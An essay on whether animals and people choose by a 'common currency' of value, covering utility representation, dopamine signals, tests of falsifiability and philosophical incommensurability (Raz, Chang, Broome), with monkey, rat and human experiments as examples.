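A monkey chooses repeatedly between different amounts of grape juice, apple juice and water. A researcher who says the monkey has a common currency might mean that its choices are consistent, that a utility function fits them, that states of its brain carry information about value and affect its choices, or that those states deserve the name "value". Observation can settle only some of these claims, but writers often move from one to another without saying so.

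### One monkey, four claims

Suppose the monkey treats one drop of grape juice as equal to three drops of apple juice, and one drop of apple juice as equal to two drops of water, whatever the amounts. If its choices are consistent, it should treat one drop of grape juice as equal to six drops of water. The researcher can test this by offering it grape juice against water. If it instead treats one drop of grape juice as equal to ten drops of water, its choices will form a cycle. It will take one drop of grape juice over eight of water, eight drops of water over three and a half of apple juice, and three and a half drops of apple juice over one of grape. Such a cycle is logically possible, so whether the monkey's choices are consistent is an empirical question.

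Suppose a monkey consistently treats one drop of grape juice as worth three drops of apple juice or six drops of water. A researcher can then give each offer 6 points per drop of grape juice, 2 per drop of apple juice and 1 per drop of water, and the monkey will always take the offer with more points. The representation theorem guarantees that she can assign numbers to offers in a way that matches any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many offers. If the monkey began to choose in cycles the next day, she would have to give up the points, but the theorem would still be true. It is an empirical fact that this monkey has a utility function, because its choices could have been inconsistent. But the utility function only expresses that consistency in numbers, so finding one isn't a second discovery about the monkey.

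The theorem shows only that some scale fits a consistent set of choices. The decision-maker need not use that scale, as the diner with the checklist, who chose consistently without one, shows. In their account of the economic model of choice, Stott and Redish conflate the theorem with a claim about the brain. They say that consistent choice mathematically requires a single scale that the decision-maker uses to compare options, and that one would therefore expect to find representations of value in the nervous system.

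Whether the monkey also has a process currency is a separate empirical question. To answer it, the researcher would have to record from the monkey's brain and then interfere with the activity she found, and either step could produce evidence against the realist's view.

Whether a process currency can exist without consistent choices depends on the definition. Spurrett defines its internal states as carrying information about values in a pattern currency. If no ranking fitted an agent's choices even roughly, and its behaviour didn't track fitness either, the states would have no such values to carry information about. Sripada defines a currency by how the mechanism works, so an agent could have one and still choose in cycles. A badly inconsistent monkey could therefore have a process currency under Sripada's definition but not under Spurrett's, even if everyone agreed about all its choices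 and the activity of every cell.

### What to call the signal

More recordings wouldn't settle a disagreement about what to call a cell's activity, but the name isn't arbitrary. Someone who hears that a cell represents the value of grape juice will expect it to respond less once the monkey has drunk enough. If the name is "common value", she will also expect the same scale to cover food and shelter. Researchers can test these expectations, and if they fail, the name is misleading even if someone's definition permits it.

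Evidence can also count against more specific names for the scale. Some theorists think that people and animals compare options on a scale of pleasure and pain. Spurrett mentions mountaineers as a problem for this view, because they seem motivated to do things that involve considerable pain. He adds that most brain scientists who study the question now think that wanting something and enjoying it depend on different processes. If they are right, a signal that determines what an animal pursues could measure how much it wants things without measuring pleasure.

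Dopamine is a harder case. Researchers have long described it as a signal that teaches animals about reward by registering the difference between the reward they expected and the one they got. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured its release in rats during sensory preconditioning. In such tasks, an animal first learns that one neutral cue, such as a tone, comes before another, such as a light. It then learns that the second cue comes before food, and the experimenter tests how it reacts to the first. In two regions of the striatum, dopamine release followed errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward.

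These results could mean that dopamine carries information about value and other things, or that it registers surprises in general, including surprises about reward. They make it harder to call a dopamine signal a measure of value just because it responds to reward, since an experiment that used only rewards would have missed its other responses.

### Whether competing options must share a scale

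Some writers hold that options must share a scale to compete at all. Spurrett quotes a version of the final common path argument by the psychologist George Ainslie, who wrote that if the selection of behaviours is determinate, "there must be a means of comparing them along a common dimension". The word "must" makes this sound like a conclusion one could reach without studying any particular animal.

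The argument depends on what "compete" means. If behaviours compete whenever an animal can't perform them together, a fixed override like the sea slug's can settle the competition without any comparison. If "compete" means that the animal compares how much it wants each option, then competing options must share some standard of comparison. But that is true by definition, and which of an animal's behaviours compete in this sense remains an open question.

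One drive can win every conflict between two drives without the drives sharing a common scale. The rules of rock-paper-scissors settle every match between two different moves, but no scale of strength could rank rock above scissors, scissors above paper and paper above rock. If an animal's drives followed similar rules, one would always win when any two conflicted.

A definition can hide the same step. Kuwabara and colleagues begin their report on mice by writing that economic choice "entails computing and comparing the subjective values of different goods". If this sentence is a definition, every economic choice must involve computed values. The diner with the checklist then makes no economic choices, and a researcher must look inside a mouse before she can say that it has made one. If the sentence is a hypothesis about what mice do when they choose between water and sugar water, it could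 be false, and experiments like theirs could support it.

Spurrett takes Ainslie's argument seriously but doubts that any general argument can establish a common currency. He thinks people approximately have one some of the time, and that this is a contingent fact about them. Sripada also says he is not offering the claim as a conceptual truth.

Attributionists agree that whether an agent chooses consistently is an empirical question, but they deny that having a currency also depends on the agent's internal states. Suppose new experiments showed that the cells the researcher had been recording play no part in the monkey's choices. A realist who had identified the currency with those cells would have to look for it elsewhere or give up the claim that the monkey has one. An attributionist could keep that claim, because the monkey would still treat one drop of grape juice as equal to six drops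 of water. She would have to revise it only if the monkey started choosing inconsistently.

The attributionist and the realist could therefore agree on all the facts about the monkey's choices and brain, and disagree only about which of those facts make it true that the monkey has a currency. Realists and eliminativists more often disagree about the facts themselves, such as whether a signal covers different goods or affects choices.

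### Whether any finding could refute the view

Critics often complain that the common currency view is unfalsifiable. If an experiment finds no scale in use when an animal chooses, a defender can say that the animal used one earlier, when it was learning. If the learning doesn't seem to involve a scale either, she can say that the animal used one to decide which of its systems to follow.

Sripada replies that his view rests on specific hypotheses about how people learn, compare options, and select among systems and heuristics. Researchers can test each hypothesis, and he accepts that the view would be false if evidence overturned all or most of them. The hypotheses make detailed predictions and have rivals, so they could turn out to be wrong. He names one very general rival, predictive processing. Its supporters explain choice by the brain's attempts to reduce errors in its predictions, and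 claim that the brain needs no separate representation of value.

Refuting the hypotheses would remove much of the support for a common currency, but it would not by itself show that there isn't one. Each hypothesis implies that people use a common scale for something, but people could use one even if the hypothesis were wrong. For example, if multi-attribute decision field theory failed to predict how people choose cars, another model that adds up advantages on one scale might succeed.

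Sripada gives a better test earlier in the same article. He says the view is false in a given area if strong evidence of several kinds shows that people choose among options there by another method, such as fixed rules or rankings. This test requires evidence for a rival mechanism, and it allows the view to fail in one area and hold in another. To apply it, defenders of the view have to say in advance what the scale is supposed to do.

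Suppose someone claims that people choose among flats by a scale of value. An experimenter could change the rents and sizes by various amounts without changing any flat's rank on either. If people's choices never responded to these changes, but responded whenever the ranks changed, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Failing to find the scale in one part of the brain would be much weaker evidence. Gardner and colleagues silenced the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats kept choosing as before. That result counted only against a scale that depends on that area.

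A claim about learning needs a different test. A rat could be given a choice between a left passage, where it finds food and sometimes gets a mild shock, and a right passage, where it gets neither. If the rat learns from a single total of good and bad results, extra food should make up for a weak enough shock, and the rat should learn to go left. If no amount of food made up for any shock that it tried to avoid, the rat would seem to learn from food and safety separately. The experimenter would have to include very weak shocks, because even on a common scale, food might have a maximum value too low to outweigh strong ones.

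Animals may also learn in a way that doesn't depend on reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* concludes that some dopamine activity teaches animals this way, by signaling the difference between what an animal does and how strongly its brain predicted that it would do it. Suppose a rat's predicted tendency to turn left is 0.6 and it turns left. The error is 0.4, and if the brain corrects a quarter of it, the tendency rises to 0.7. The next left turn will raise it again, whether or not the rat finds food.

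Such a signal would not show that animals lack a scale for learning, because it works alongside the ordinary reward signal in the models that predict it. But if an experimenter tracked a habit from the beginning and found that it grew with repetition regardless of differences in reward, that would be evidence that the animal learned the habit without a currency. This would not refute Sripada's claim that all reinforcement learning uses a common currency, because a process that ignores reward isn't reinforcement learning. It would count against the claim that the animal acquired this habit by reinforcement learning.

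The remaining possibility is that the scale selects among systems or methods. Evidence against this would be that people switch between careful calculation and habit according to a fixed cue, such as a ticking clock, even when switching earns them less. The experiment by Kool and colleagues found the opposite. But a defender can't keep moving the scale to a higher level of selection. Selecting a method by value itself requires a method, so at some point people must use one they did not select by comparing values.

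Each version of the view is testable once someone has stated it. The claim that a scale operates somewhere, at some time, is much harder to refute. It also explains much less, because it doesn't predict what would change any particular choice.

Critics of the view have a similar problem. Walasek and Brown hold that no common scale connects people's covering values, but admit that it is hard to "prove a negative". They argue instead that many puzzling findings become less surprising without a common scale. They cite, for example, a finding by Ivo Vlaev and colleagues that the amount people paid for pain relief depended strongly on how much money they had available. A common scale could explain some of this if each extra dollar is worth less to people who have more, but it could not explain a large effect from a sum too small to make anyone noticeably richer.

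Walasek and Brown can explain a preference reversal by saying that the person's covering value has changed, and steady trade-offs between two attributes by saying that both serve the same covering value. To make their view testable, they have to identify covering values independently of the choices those values are meant to explain. Suppose people first said which attributes of a job candidate mattered for teaching and which for research. If they then traded the two groups off against each other in fine and stable steps, without any further common goal, that would count against the view.

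### Incommensurable values

Philosophers use "incommensurable" for a different claim that sounds like Walasek and Brown's. Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents his example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so the careers are apparently not equally good either.

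One reply to this argument is that one career might be better although nobody can tell which. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer about how the careers compare. Ruth Chang thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others argue that the meaning of comparative words rules out incommensurability, because if two things can be compared in some respect, one must be at least as good as the other. These replies concern what it takes for one life to be better than another, and a scan of the person's brain would not help decide which reply is right.

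Someone can have a common scale even if the options are incommensurable in Raz's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. A student could therefore prefer law to music, and might choose it because her brain registers law at 8 and music at 7, but that would not make law the better career. Conversely, if two savings accounts differ only in the interest they pay, one is clearly better, but a customer might still choose between them by the colour of the bank's logo.

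The argument from small improvements has a psychological version about a person's preferences instead of the value of the careers. Suppose the student has no preference between law and music. If the two are exactly tied on her internal scale, a small rise in a lawyer's pay should make her prefer law. If she still has no preference, the two were not tied, and her preferences are incomplete. No complete ranking fits them, even though they contain no cycle. This is hard to detect from choices, because she has to do something, and an observer who sees her choose music can't tell whether she preferred it or picked it without a preference.

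She may still have a scale even if the pay rise has no visible effect. If her scale is noisy, a small improvement might raise her chance of choosing law from 50% to 51%, and an experimenter would need many thousands of choices to be confident of the difference. She might also fail to notice the improvement. It would be better evidence that she lacks a common scale if large improvements in one career also made no difference, as long as they did not change which career was ahead in pay, security or enjoyment.

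People's refusal to put a price on something is another possible source of evidence. Raz imagines someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks that believing money and companionship to be incommensurable is part of what makes a person capable of that kind of relationship. He does not think that companionship is worth more than money. But an observer who sees the person turn down every offer could explain the refusals just as well by a ranking that puts companionship above any amount of money. Such a ranking is consistent, and it is no harder to understand than the diner's preference for any warm meal over any cold one.

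Spurrett discusses a 2012 experiment by Gregory Berns and colleagues that also looked for evidence in the brain. Participants chose between opposing statements about themselves. Some were trivial, such as being a Coke drinker, and others concerned what the researchers called sacred values, such as whether they believed in killing an entire people. In a surprise auction, participants could then earn up to $100 by signing a statement disavowing a choice. They sold their answers about sacred values far less often than the trivial ones. The values they refused to sell were associated with greater activity in two brain regions that earlier research had linked to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people handle sacred values by applying rules of right and wrong instead of weighing costs and benefits.

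With a maximum of $100, the auction couldn't distinguish someone who would never sell from someone who would sell for $5,000. The brain activity is some evidence for a rule, but the researchers didn't interfere with that activity, so it doesn't show how people would choose without it. Spurrett adds that even a sacred value has to overcome temptation to affect what someone does, which suggests to him that the two must share some kind of motivating force. But a rule that removed the tempting option before any weighing began could produce the same refusal. Spurrett proposes studying people whose sacred values conflict with each other, such as nurses who have to decide which patients to treat first. A rule against trading either value for money doesn't determine what to do when the two conflict.
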